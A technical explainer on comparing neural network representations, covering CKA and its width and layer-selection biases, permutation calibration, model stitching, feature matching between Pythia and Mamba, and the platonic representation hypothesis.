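For networks A and B and their four inputs, the numerator is 0.25 and each norm in the denominator is $\sqrt{1.25}$, so CKA is 0.25/1.25, or 0.2. The score is low even though the two sets of lists have the same shape. In each network, two inputs share a point, and the other two lie one unit away from it in perpendicular directions. But the inputs that share a point are "left only" and "right only" in A, and "neither" and "both" in B. If the same two inputs shared a point in both networks, CKA would be 1.

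Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on networks of the same design trained from different random seeds, where a good measure should match each layer with its counterpart. CKA did this reliably, unlike older measures that are unaffected by any invertible linear transformation of a layer's activations.

CKA compares all of a layer's activations, whether or not the rest of the network uses them. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) gives the example of adding 1,000 units of random noise to a layer. CKA between the old and new versions falls below 1, even though the new layer still contains everything the old one did and the next layer can give the noise zero weight.

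### Counting shared neighbours

The mutual nearest-neighbour score, which Huh and colleagues used for the Platonic hypothesis, ignores distances and asks only which inputs are close to which. For each input $i$, find its $k$ nearest neighbours in one representation, $N_X(i)$, and in the other, $N_Y(i)$. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

$$\mathrm{mKNN}_k(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

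Suppose network C represents each of six words by one number, network D represents each word by two numbers, and $k=2$.

| Word | In C | In D | Nearest two in C | Nearest two in D | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | (0, 0) | dog, horse | dog, horse | 2 |
| dog | 1 | (0, 1) | cat, horse | cat, horse | 2 |
| horse | 3 | (3, 0) | dog, cat | car, bus | 0 |
| car | 10 | (5, 0) | bus, train | bus, horse | 1 |
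| bus | 12 | (5, 1) | car, train | car, horse | 1 |
| train | 15 | (9, 1) | bus, car | bus, car | 2 |

The networks share 8 of 12 neighbours, so the score is 0.67. They differ mainly on "horse", which C places with the animals and D with the vehicles. CKA for the same six words is 0.91.

If "train" in D moves from (9, 1) to (90, 1), no word's nearest neighbours change, so the neighbour score is still 0.67. CKA falls to 0.46 because one distant point now dominates D's table. That drop is useful if the distance means something, since the neighbour score misses it, but it is an exaggeration if "train" is just an outlier.

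When the two measures disagree, the cause can be hard to identify, because they differ in two ways. The neighbour score is local and uses only the identity of the neighbours, whereas CKA covers all pairs and uses the sizes of their dot products. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these differences with a measure that covers the whole set but still does not compare distances. The measure uses the minimum spanning tree of each representation, which is the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs, and counts the links that appear in both trees. For the original six words, the trees share four of their five links (cat–dog, horse–car, car–bus and bus–train), a score of 0.8. The groups therefore connect in mostly the same way in C and D, even though the neighbours of "horse" differ.

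### High scores from unrelated representations

A score of 0.67 or 0.91 is hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated representations would score. If two representations are unrelated, each neighbour in one has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of being a neighbour in the other, so the expected neighbour score is also $k/(n-1)$. For the six words this is 2/5, or 0.4, which makes 0.67 less impressive. With 1,024 inputs and $k=10$ it is about 0.01. Layer width does not affect it.

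CKA is much worse in this respect. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that for independent representations with widths $d_x$ and $d_y$, whose units are uncorrelated and have variance 1,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\tfrac{1}{n-1}X^\top Y\right\|_F^2\right]=\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

This is the numerator of CKA, up to a constant that cancels. The true correlations are all zero, but each estimate is slightly off, and a wide layer has many estimates to square and add.

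A rough calculation, which is not in their paper, turns this into a chance level for CKA. Let both layers have width $d$ and normally distributed activity. The squared norm of each layer's own covariance table is then about $d$ from its diagonal plus $d^2/(n-1)$ from the errors elsewhere. Dividing the numerator by this gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{d^2/(n-1)}{d+d^2/(n-1)}=\frac{d}{n-1+d}$$

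With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers of width 768 would score about 0.43, and two of width 4,096 would score about 0.80. Real layers vary much more in some directions than in others, so they behave like narrower layers and should have lower chance scores. Using more inputs also lowers the chance score, to an estimated 0.04 for width 4,096 with 100,000 inputs.

Width also inflates the score when the two representations are related. Gröger and colleagues construct pairs whose true CKA is $\rho^2$, for any $\rho$ between 0 and 1, and prove that if the number of inputs is fixed, the measured CKA approaches 1 as the width grows. When the width is very large, random vectors are almost at right angles to one another and almost equally long. The two tables of dot products therefore become nearly identical, with one large value repeated down the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere. Larger models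 are usually wider, so measured CKA can rise with model size for this reason alone.

A formula from statistics corrects much of this by removing the diagonal entries, which only compare each input with itself. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) compares the two versions on matrices of random numbers, with 1,024 inputs and between 10 and 250,000 units, and finds that the uncorrected score is highly sensitive to the ratio of units to inputs. But the corrected score can be far too low, even for perfectly aligned representations, when both the inputs and the recorded units are small samples, according to *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025). This is a serious problem for brain recordings, which capture a few of many neurons, but less so for artificial networks, where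 researchers can read every unit.

### The best of many layers

A second distortion comes from choosing which layers to compare. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers often compute the score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 pairs, and two with 32 layers give 1,024. If each pair of unrelated layers had a 1 per cent chance of scoring above some level, and the pairs were independent, the highest of 144 scores would exceed that level 76 per cent of the time, and the highest of 1,024 almost always.

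Neighbouring layers are similar, so the pairs are not really independent and the true effect is smaller. Gröger and colleagues prove a bound that does not need independence. With $M$ pairs of layers, the expected maximum for unrelated models is at most

$$\mu+C\,\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$$

where $\mu$ is the average chance score, $\sigma$ describes how widely chance scores vary, and $C$ is a constant. The second term grows slowly, by only 18 per cent from 144 pairs to 1,024, so width is probably the larger problem for CKA. But deeper models tend to be wider too, and then both effects push in the same direction.

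### Shuffling the inputs

Gröger and colleagues correct for width and depth together by measuring the chance level of each comparison directly:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers on the real data and take the maximum. Call it $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the inputs for the second model, so that (for example) the first model's list for "cat" is now paired with the second model's list for "bus". Use the same shuffle for all of its layers. Each model's width and internal geometry stay the same, but the correspondence between the models is gone.
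3. Compute all the scores again and take the maximum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 at least 200 times, with a new shuffle each time.
5. Sort the shuffled maxima together with $T_{\text{obs}}$ and find the value $\tau$ that cuts off the top 5 per cent. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of the 201 values.
6. Rescale the real score so that $\tau$ becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

$$T_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\;0\right)$$

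Suppose two pairs of models both have a raw CKA of 0.85. The calibrated score is 0.83 if the pair is narrow and has a threshold of 0.12, but only 0.21 if the pair is wide and has a threshold of 0.81.

The maximum across layer pairs has to be recalculated for each shuffle. When Gröger and colleagues calibrated each pair separately and took the maximum afterwards, scores for unrelated models still rose with depth. With the maximum recalculated each time, unrelated models score above zero at most 5 per cent of the time. The procedure works for any measure with a known upper limit, and in their tests it closely agrees with the corrected formula for CKA. It also changes the evidence for the Platonic hypothesis, because the rise in CKA with model size largely disappears while the rise in the neighbour score remains.

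Network A's four lists can be paired with B's in only 24 ways, so we can check every shuffle. Four pairings give a CKA of 1, sixteen give 0.6, and four, including the true pairing, give 0.2. The average is 0.6, so A and B, at 0.2, are less alike than expected by chance. With only four inputs, even a perfect match would be weak evidence that the networks are similar, because one shuffle in six gives a CKA of 1.

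The guarantee depends on the inputs being interchangeable. If they come in groups, such as several frames from each of many videos, shuffling them freely destroys the grouping as well as the correspondence between the networks, so the researcher has to keep the groups intact when shuffling.

Even a proper shuffle only tests whether two representations are related at all, which is an easy test to pass for networks that receive the same photographs. Two photographs with similar pixels will probably get similar representations in almost any network, including an untrained one. When Gröger and colleagues passed the same inputs through unrelated random networks, calibrated CKA stayed at zero, but those inputs were random numbers that didn't resemble one another as photographs can. A score well above the shuffled level therefore doesn't show that training produced the similarity. Comparison with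 untrained networks would help to show whether it did.

### Stitching one network to another

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Bansal and colleagues developed a method from 2015 in which a researcher takes the front layers of network B, the back layers of network A, and a simple trainable layer $s$ to connect them. Both networks stay frozen while $s$ learns. The result is a stitching penalty:

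$$\text{penalty}=\min_{s}\;\mathcal{L}\big(A_{\text{back}}\circ s\circ B_{\text{front}}\big)-\mathcal{L}(A)$$

The penalty is the extra loss or error from replacing A's front layers with B's. A penalty of 3 percentage points means that A makes 3 more mistakes per 100 images with B's front layers than with its own. This makes the penalty easier to interpret than CKA, since no one knows how a CKA of 0.8 translates into performance.

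The connecting layer has to be simple, usually linear, or it could learn the task by itself. Bansal and colleagues checked this by stitching an untrained front to a trained back, which added a lot of error. Swapping front layers between image networks of the same architecture trained from different seeds added at most about 3 percentage points of error. Stitching together networks trained with and without labels added about 5 points, while CKA for such pairs ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. They took this as support for what they call the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks have roughly the same internal representations.

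Networks A and B show why this doesn't follow. A's back subtracts its second number from its first, and B's back adds its two numbers. A connecting layer that turns $(a, b)$ into $(a-b,\ 0)$ can attach A's front to B's back, and the stitched network gives the right answer in all four cases. Attaching B's front to A's back works equally well with a layer that turns $(a, b)$ into $(a+b,\ 0)$. The penalty is zero in both directions, even though CKA is below chance and the two networks give different answers when the switches are set halfway.

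Almudévar and Ortega (2026) show in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that successful stitching in one direction means only that the front network keeps whatever the back network needs for the task, so a fair test has to go both ways. The result also depends on how flexible the connecting layer is and how detailed the task is. Similarity on a detailed task guarantees similarity on any coarser version of it, but the reverse isn't true. For example, A and B pass when the task is to tell whether exactly one switch is on, but they would fail if the task were to tell which one, because A has the same list for "left only" and "right only".

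Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) had already found in *Model Stitching* that a late layer of one small image network could feed a much earlier layer of another through a connecting layer, and the combined network would still be highly accurate. They suspected that the connecting layer had learned a representation that happened to produce the right answers but differed from the one the earlier layer normally receives.

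Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, built cases where two networks can be stitched together successfully even though they rely on different information. They trained one network to name the colour of plain patches and another to recognise grey handwritten digits. They then assigned each colour to a digit and used the patches to train a layer connecting the colour network to the digit network. The stitched network was right 100 per cent of the time at every layer they tried, compared with 99.0 per cent for the digit network on its own task. The patches contained no shapes, so no information about the shape of a digit could have reached the digit network.

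They also replaced the front network with made-up representations. For each class they picked a random point, scattered noise around it, and fed the results into a network trained on ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was under 5 per cent when the noise entered at either of the first two points in the network, but 97 to 100 per cent from the third point on, compared with 76 per cent for the ImageNet network alone.

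The likely explanation is that all the inputs of a class form a tight cluster, and a linear layer can move each cluster to where the back network's inputs for that class normally lie. This works regardless of why the inputs belong together. When Smith and colleagues spread the noise out so that the clusters overlapped, accuracy fell. They also succeeded in stitching a digit network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that its back half classified every 0 as a 1.

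Unlike in ordinary stitching, the connecting layer in these tests learns a new task, and its training labels supply the link between red patches and the digit 0. In a more conventional test, every image contained both a digit and its matching colour. A network trained to go by colour could still be stitched to one trained to go by shape, but the colour network may have passed on some information about shape. Stitching can also fail. When a network trained to ignore texture fed the ordinary ImageNet network, the combination reached at most 49 per cent. Such a failure is ambiguous, because training may have missed a connecting layer that works.

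Two other proposals keep stitching but make the test stricter. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* accepts the criticism and attributes the problem to stitching ignoring which input changes leave each network's answer the same. For example, changing the digit doesn't affect a colour network's answer, but it does affect a digit network's. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends direct matching, which trains the connecting layer to reproduce the back network's usual representation rather than just to give the right answers. This would distinguish A from B, because A has the same list for "left only" and "right only", and no linear layer can turn that one list into B's two different ones.

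## Same data, different architecture: do the internal features match?

Networks A and B give the same answers with different internals, but they have only two possible answers. A language model assigns a probability to every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Those probabilities constrain its internals much more, and in one idealised case they determine the last layer almost completely.

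### When equal outputs force equal representations

Most language models end in the same way, whatever their architecture. The network turns the text so far, $x$, into a list of $M$ numbers in its last layer, $f(x)$. It also stores a list of $M$ numbers, $g(y)$, for each token $y$. A token's score is the dot product of the two lists, and the model converts the scores to probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)^\top g(y')\big)}$$

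Suppose two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every text and every token. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that their last layers must then match up to one invertible matrix $A$:

$$f'(x)=A\,f(x)\quad\text{for every } x$$

It does not matter how each network computes $f$. One could be a transformer and the other an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network.

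The proof starts by dividing the probability of one token, $a$, by that of another, $b$. The sum in the denominator cancels, and taking the logarithm leaves $(g(a)-g(b))^\top f(x)$. The two models assign the same probabilities, so this number is the same for both. Each pair of tokens therefore gives one linear equation for $f(x)$, and $M$ independent equations determine all $M$ entries.

For this to work, the vocabulary must have at least $M+1$ tokens, and the differences between their $g$ lists must point in $M$ independent directions. GPT-2 easily has enough, with about 50,000 tokens. Networks A and B each have two units but only two possible answers, which give one equation when two are needed. That equation fixes the difference of the two units in A and the sum of the two units in B, which agree, but leaves everything else about the units free to vary.

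The theorem covers only the last layer, so earlier layers could still differ. Because $A$ can stretch some directions more than others, two models with identical outputs could also have a CKA below 1. The theorem's most serious limitation is that it requires the outputs to be exactly equal, which never happens in practice.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, show that nearly equal outputs are not enough. A small version of their construction needs only four words and two dimensions. In each model, every text that should continue with "cat" has its representation at the point for "cat", and likewise for the other words:

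| Next word | Point in model 1 | Point in model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| car | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| bus | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Each word's list $g$ has length $\rho$ and points in the same direction as the word's point. No matrix maps model 1's points to model 2's. Both models have "cat" at (1, 0), so the matrix would have to leave that point fixed. It would then also fix the opposite point, (−1, 0), where model 1 has "car", but model 2 has "car" at (0, 1).

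The outputs, however, become almost identical as $\rho$ grows, even though the points do not move. At $\rho=1$ the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models is 0.124. At $\rho=10$ it is 0.0005, and both models give the right word a probability of 99.99 per cent. The least likely wrong word still differs between the models, but all the wrong words now have tiny probabilities.

The theorem and the loss differ in how much weight they give to unlikely tokens. After "the cat sat on the", the proof relies on the ratio between the probabilities of "carburettor" and "xylophone" as much as on any other ratio. The loss hardly depends on it, because neither word ever comes next. Training therefore does little to enforce many of the equations that the proof needs.

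Nielsen and colleagues also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and found that some performed similarly well but had quite different representations. Language models might be more alike than these classifiers, because each CIFAR-10 image has only one right label, while text often has several plausible continuations, so a language model has to get more of the probability ratios right. Roeder and colleagues report that representations come closer to a linear match with more data, larger networks and longer training, and Nielsen and colleagues found the same for wider networks on artificial data. Theory alone cannot show how similar two real models are.

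### Matching features between Pythia and Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared two models feature by feature: Pythia-160M, a transformer with about 160 million weights, and Mamba-130M, a state-space model with about 130 million. Both were trained on The Pile, use the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and represent each token with 768 numbers per layer. Pythia has 12 layers and Mamba has 24.

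Individual units were no use for the comparison. When Wang and colleagues looked for pairs of units that were active on the same tokens in both models, they found almost none. They therefore trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer of each model. For a layer's activity $x$, the features and the reconstruction are

$$f_i(x)=\max\big(0,\; w_i^\top x+b_i\big),\qquad \hat{x}=\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $d_i$ is its direction. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises the total strength of the features, so most features are zero for any given token. Each autoencoder had 24,576 features, giving totals of about 295,000 for Pythia and 590,000 for Mamba.

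Wang and colleagues then ran both models on a million tokens of web text and recorded the strength of every feature on every token. For each Pythia feature, they calculated its correlation with every Mamba feature in every layer and kept the highest. They repeated the procedure with two other partners in place of Mamba:

| Pythia's features compared with those of | What differs | Mean best correlation |
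|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model, with new autoencoders | Autoencoder training | 0.81 |
| A Pythia model trained from another seed | Autoencoder training, starting weights, order of the data | 0.76 |
| Mamba | All of these, and the architecture | 0.74 |

Architecture accounts for little of the gap between 0.74 and a perfect score of 1. Even two autoencoders trained on the same layer of the same model find somewhat different features, and they score only 0.81. Comparing two Pythia models trained from different seeds lowers the score to 0.76. Changing the architecture as well lowers it by just 0.02 more, so by this measure Mamba is almost as similar to Pythia as a second Pythia is.

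The results varied by feature. For more than 60 per cent of Pythia's features, the match in Mamba was about as good as the match in the second Pythia. For 90 per cent, the correlation in Mamba was between 0.22 lower and 0.14 higher than in the second Pythia. A drop of 0.22 is large, so some features may well depend on the architecture.

Taking the highest correlation favours Mamba, because each Pythia feature had twice as many candidate matches in Mamba as in the second Pythia. Changing the architecture therefore probably lowers the correlation by somewhat more than 0.02. The extra candidates may have only a modest effect, though, because the scores were higher when Wang and colleagues searched from Mamba's features to Pythia's, with half as many candidates. They attribute the higher scores to Mamba having a larger share of simple features.

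Simple features match best. Over 30 per cent of Pythia's features correlated above 0.95 with a feature in Mamba, and pairs with correlations near 1 typically respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a suffix. Pairs that respond to something more complex, such as sentence structure, usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Two such features can be active in the same kinds of passage but at different strengths, which lowers the correlation. Most features with correlations below about 0.2 had no discernible meaning. Wang and colleagues checked this pattern by having GPT-4o rate each feature's complexity from the ten examples that activated it most. Simpler features did tend to have better matches.

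A near-perfect match on a simple feature is weak evidence that two models have learned the same thing. A feature for an opening bracket almost copies the input, so even an untrained network might have one, and the study didn't include an untrained network for comparison. Simple features also lower the average measured effect of architecture, because they match well in every comparison. If the best-matched 30 per cent of features show no effect, the average drop for the rest is about 0.03 instead of 0.02, which is still smaller than the effect of changing the random seed.

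The features also appeared in a similar order through the layers. For example, a feature in layer 4 of Pythia, a third of the way through the model, usually had its match around layer 8 of Mamba, also a third of the way through. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with RWKV-169M, a recurrent model with a different design, and got nearly the same results, with slightly lower correlations.

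### The same algorithm, one token late

Matching features are active on the same tokens, but the models might still use them differently. Wang and colleagues looked at one case in detail. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, a language model often predicts B. In a transformer, this prediction comes mostly from two attention components. The first copies information about A to the position of B. When A reappears, the second uses this information to find B and predict it.

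Mamba has no attention, so Wang and colleagues traced the computation with path patching. They ran the model on a prompt in which B had been replaced by another token, then copied one piece of internal activity from that run into a run on the original prompt. They measured how far the score for B fell. Copying the state of layer 17 lowered the score by 8 to 10, whether the two occurrences of A were 8 tokens apart or 128. A drop of 8 cuts the odds of B about 3,000-fold. Layer 20 had a smaller effect, and most other layers had almost none.

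Mamba and the transformer work in much the same way. Both combine A with B, store the combination, and look it up when A appears again. But Mamba stores it one token later than the transformer does. A short convolution, which mixes the latest few tokens, combines A and B at the token after B, and the information enters the state only then. When Wang and colleagues patched the input to the state at B, the score barely changed. A researcher who looked for the information only where a transformer stores it would therefore have missed it.

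They found the same delay on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to", where the model should predict "Mary". Nothing in the architecture seems to require the delay, and they do not know why it develops. The models share an algorithm but are not equally good at using it, since Mamba models still lose exact details from long texts.

### Two later comparisons without a baseline

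Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether internal features match across architectures. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) report that Mamba and a transformer have an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of only 0.23, and that only 5 per cent of features transfer from one architecture to the other. They conclude that features which look alike often encode different information.

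These figures come from a single appendix paragraph that does not define the scores or give comparable figures for two models of the same architecture, so the 5 per cent is impossible to interpret. Two transformers trained from different seeds have different coordinate systems, so a feature copied directly from one to the other would probably fail too.

The models differ in more than architecture. The Mamba model was trained on The Pile, whereas Mohan and colleagues describe their transformer, GPT-2 Small, as trained on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Their autoencoder compresses 768 numbers to 230, whereas Wang and colleagues' expands them to 24,576. Mohan and colleagues intended theirs as a compact summary of the activity, so its features need not correspond to individual concepts.

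Mohan and colleagues also removed parts of each model's internal activity that seemed to carry factual knowledge, then measured perplexity on nine kinds of fact, such as capitals and continents. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.) Mamba's perplexity rose for all nine, to between 1.5 and 5.7 times its earlier value. The transformer's rose for two and fell for seven. The researchers take this as a sign that Mamba concentrates its knowledge in fewer places. But the method may have missed the places where the transformer stores facts, since the removal made it better at predicting most kinds of fact.

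Nagaraj, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, reach the opposite conclusion. They compared the middle layers of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia, and report that 99.98 per cent of Mamba's features align with a feature in Pythia. They count two features as aligned if their Jaccard score is above 0.35, which means that both are active on more than 35 per cent of the tokens on which at least one is active.

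Nagaraj and colleagues chose this threshold after seeing the scores, and all 12,288 best scores lay between 0.23 and 0.41. If two features are active equally often, a score of 0.35 means that each is active on only about half of the other's tokens. At the highest score, 0.41, the overlap is still only about 58 per cent. For rare features that are either on or off, this would be a correlation of roughly 0.58, which is lower than the average for the matches that Wang and colleagues found. The difference may come partly from the method, because Nagaraj and colleagues searched only one layer of Pythia and counted a feature as active however weak its activation was.

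The scores could even be due to chance, depending on how often the features are active, which the paper does not report. Two unrelated features have an expected Jaccard score of 0.005 if each is active on 1 per cent of tokens, but 0.33 if each is active on half of them. The best match among Pythia's 32,768 features could score even higher. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge that they have no chance baseline. All but three of the features scored between 0.35 and 0.41, which is also suspicious because some single-token features should have matched almost perfectly, as they did for Wang and colleagues.

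Nagaraj and colleagues also looked at the few features below their threshold. One Mamba feature was active on times in tables, slashes in web addresses and the hyphen in "K-12", while its closest match in Pythia responded only to the line break after a time in a table. They suggest that Mamba's limited state forces it to combine unrelated formatting details. But they point out that Mamba's autoencoder had fewer than half as many features as Pythia's, which could have caused the merging by itself.

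The two papers contradict each other less than they appear to, because they measure different things and neither establishes what score two similar models would get. Wang and colleagues did establish such a baseline, so their result deserves more weight, at least on which features the models have. Whether the models use their features in the same way is still an open question. A fair test would be to disable matching features in Pythia and Mamba and compare the effects on the output, then do the same with two Pythia models trained from different random seeds as a baseline.

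### Periodic features for numbers

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, studied a single group of features across many more architectures. They looked at the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, where a token's embedding, $e(n)$, is the list of numbers that the model stores for it. To find patterns that repeat as $n$ increases, they used a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the embeddings follow a wave of each period $T$:

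$$P(T)=\frac{1}{N}\left(\Big\|\sum_n e(n)\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T}\Big\|^2+\Big\|\sum_n e(n)\sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\Big\|^2\right)$$

With $N=1000$ numbers, a spike in $P(T)$ at $T=10$ means that part of the embedding repeats every ten numbers, as the last digit does.

Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every model they examined. These included transformers such as Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, recurrent and state-space models such as xLSTM and Falcon-Mamba, and older word embeddings such as GloVe, which come from counts of which words occur together. The spikes appeared even without a model, when the researchers plotted how often each number occurs in the training text. People probably write round numbers more often than others, which would be enough to produce this pattern.

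A spike does not mean that the model can easily use the last digit. To test this, Fu and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the remainder of $n$ after division by $T$ from the embedding. They scored it so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 100. For a controlled comparison, they trained models of roughly 300 million weights on the same 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. On the last digit ($T=10$), the transformer scored 85 and Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent design in Olmo Hybrid, scored 78. The LSTM did no better than guessing, although its spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

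They explain this with an identity. Let $\mu_r$ be the average embedding of the numbers with remainder $r$, $\mu$ the average of all the embeddings, and $\Phi_T$ the total size of the spikes at period $T$ and its harmonics. Then

$$\frac{\Phi_T}{N}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{r=0}^{T-1}\|\mu_r-\mu\|^2$$

The spikes therefore measure only how far apart the averages are, not how widely the individual numbers scatter around each average. A probe works only if that scatter is small.

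For example, suppose the embedding is one number, equal to 5 times the last digit plus $B$ times the remaining digits. If $B$ is 0.03, then 7, 17 and 27 are at 35, 35.03 and 35.06, while 8, 18 and 28 are at 40, 40.03 and 40.06. The last digits form ten separate clusters, and a probe can identify the last digit every time. If $B$ is 50, the numbers ending in 7 are at 35, 85 and 135, and those ending in 8 are at 40, 90 and 140. The last digits repeat in sequence along the line, and no linear probe can be right more than 10.9 per cent of the time. The spike at period 10 is identical in both cases.

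The next experiments kept the transformer and changed what it could learn from. The spikes survived every change, but the probe's score for the last digit did not:

| Change to training | Score for last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Only 1 number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Text cut into windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
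| Numbers replaced by runs of numbers from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced by a random one, with the same overall frequencies | About 0 |

A model that learns only how common each number is develops the spikes but cannot separate the last digits. Separating them requires training data showing which words and other numbers appear near each number. The difference also affects later learning. When Fu and colleagues trained two of these models further on addition, the one first trained on unaltered text learned much faster than the one first trained on random numbers.

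They then kept the data fixed and changed the architecture and the optimiser, comparing the widely used AdamW with a newer one called Muon:

| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |

The transformer beats Mamba-2 by 8.7 points with Muon but loses to it by 8.0 with AdamW. The choice of optimiser therefore matters about as much as the choice of architecture. Most of the changes to the data had larger effects than either.

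The LSTM is the exception, and the cause seems to be that it lacks residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input instead of replacing the input. The other three architectures have them. When Fu and colleagues added them to the LSTM, its score for the last digit rose from chance to 39, and its score for odd and even rose to 85. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference.

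This result is consistent with the theorem about equal outputs. The theorem extends to the output lists $g(y)$, and in these models the embeddings also serve as those lists. If the LSTM and the transformer had given exactly the same probabilities, their embeddings would differ only by an invertible matrix and a constant shift, and in principle the last digit would be equally easy to separate in both. The large difference in how easily it separates therefore implies that the models' predictions differ too.

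The tokenizer can matter as much as the architecture. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch only on addition, using a tokenizer that stores up to three digits in one token. With numbers of up to nine digits, the model has to add three digits at a time and carry, so each token of the answer is a sum that wraps round at 1,000. Both optimisers then led to near-perfect scores for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. With sums of at most 999, every number fits in one token and no sum wraps round. The embeddings then depended on the optimiser and the seed, and the scores stayed near chance. The features also depended on the number base, as training on base-15 addition produced features for remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15.

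Pythia and Mamba share a tokenizer and both have residual connections, so the 0.02 gap between them measures the effect of replacing attention with a fixed-size state in otherwise fairly similar designs. A plain LSTM would probably have shown a larger gap.

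## The platonic representation hypothesis and its re-tests

Pythia and Mamba were trained on the same corpus, so shared data could explain why they have similar features. Huh and colleagues propose a broader explanation, the platonic representation hypothesis. They suggest that networks are converging on one statistical model of reality because they all learn about the same world, even when they differ in objective, data and modality (the kind of data, such as images or text).

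The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and events in the world to the objects. With enough data and capacity, a network trained on photographs and a network trained on text would both learn which events are probable and which tend to occur together. The hypothesis thus claims both that networks become more alike as they grow and train on more varied data, and that they converge on a model of the world. Similarity scores can test the first claim, but they don't show what the networks are converging on.

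### Why larger models might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures toward convergence, one of which is the number of tasks. Each task a network has to do rules out some representations, so fewer are suitable for a network that does many tasks. A network that only has to tell cats from dogs could put all cats at a single point, but not if it also has to name the breed. Huh and colleagues count next-token prediction as many tasks in one, since different texts require grammar, arithmetic or knowledge of geography.

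Capacity is another pressure toward convergence. If an objective has a single best representation, a large network of any architecture is more likely to come close to it, while two small networks may fall short in different ways. This argument doesn't apply when several representations are equally good, as with networks A and B, which use different representations but both do their task perfectly.

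Large networks could also become less alike, because they have more ways to fit the same data, including needlessly complicated ones. Huh and colleagues reply that training favours simple fits and that this preference grows with size. Part of the preference comes from penalties such as weight decay, which discourages large weights, and part seems to arise without any penalty. But it makes two architectures more alike only if the same solutions are simple for both, and what counts as simple may depend on the architecture. Convolutional denoisers, for example, favour wave-like patterns that transformers do not appear to favour.

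### An idealised world

Huh and colleagues also describe a simplified world in which they can prove convergence. The world is a series of separate events. A camera turns each event into a picture, and a writer turns it into a piece of text. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations and has to tell pairs that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. It scores a pair by the dot product of the two representations, and the best possible score is the logarithm of the odds that the pair is genuine. Up to a constant $c$, this is

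$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+c$$

Here $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that the two observations occur together, and $P(x_a)$ and $P(x_b)$ are their separate probabilities. The logarithm is called pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It is zero if two things occur together as often as they would by chance, and positive if they occur together more often. Suppose snow makes up 5 per cent of events and penguins 1 per cent. By chance, they would occur together in 0.05 per cent of pairs. If the true figure is 0.4 per cent, their PMI is $\log 8$, or 2.08.

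Now assume that every event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption. The penguin picture then occurs exactly as often as the penguin caption, and in the same company. All the probabilities carry over, so the PMI for two pictures equals the PMI for the two matching captions. An image learner and a text learner that both reach their optimum will have the same table of dot products, up to a constant, although neither has received any of the other's data. (The proof also needs the world to be smooth enough for dot products to reproduce the PMI table exactly.)

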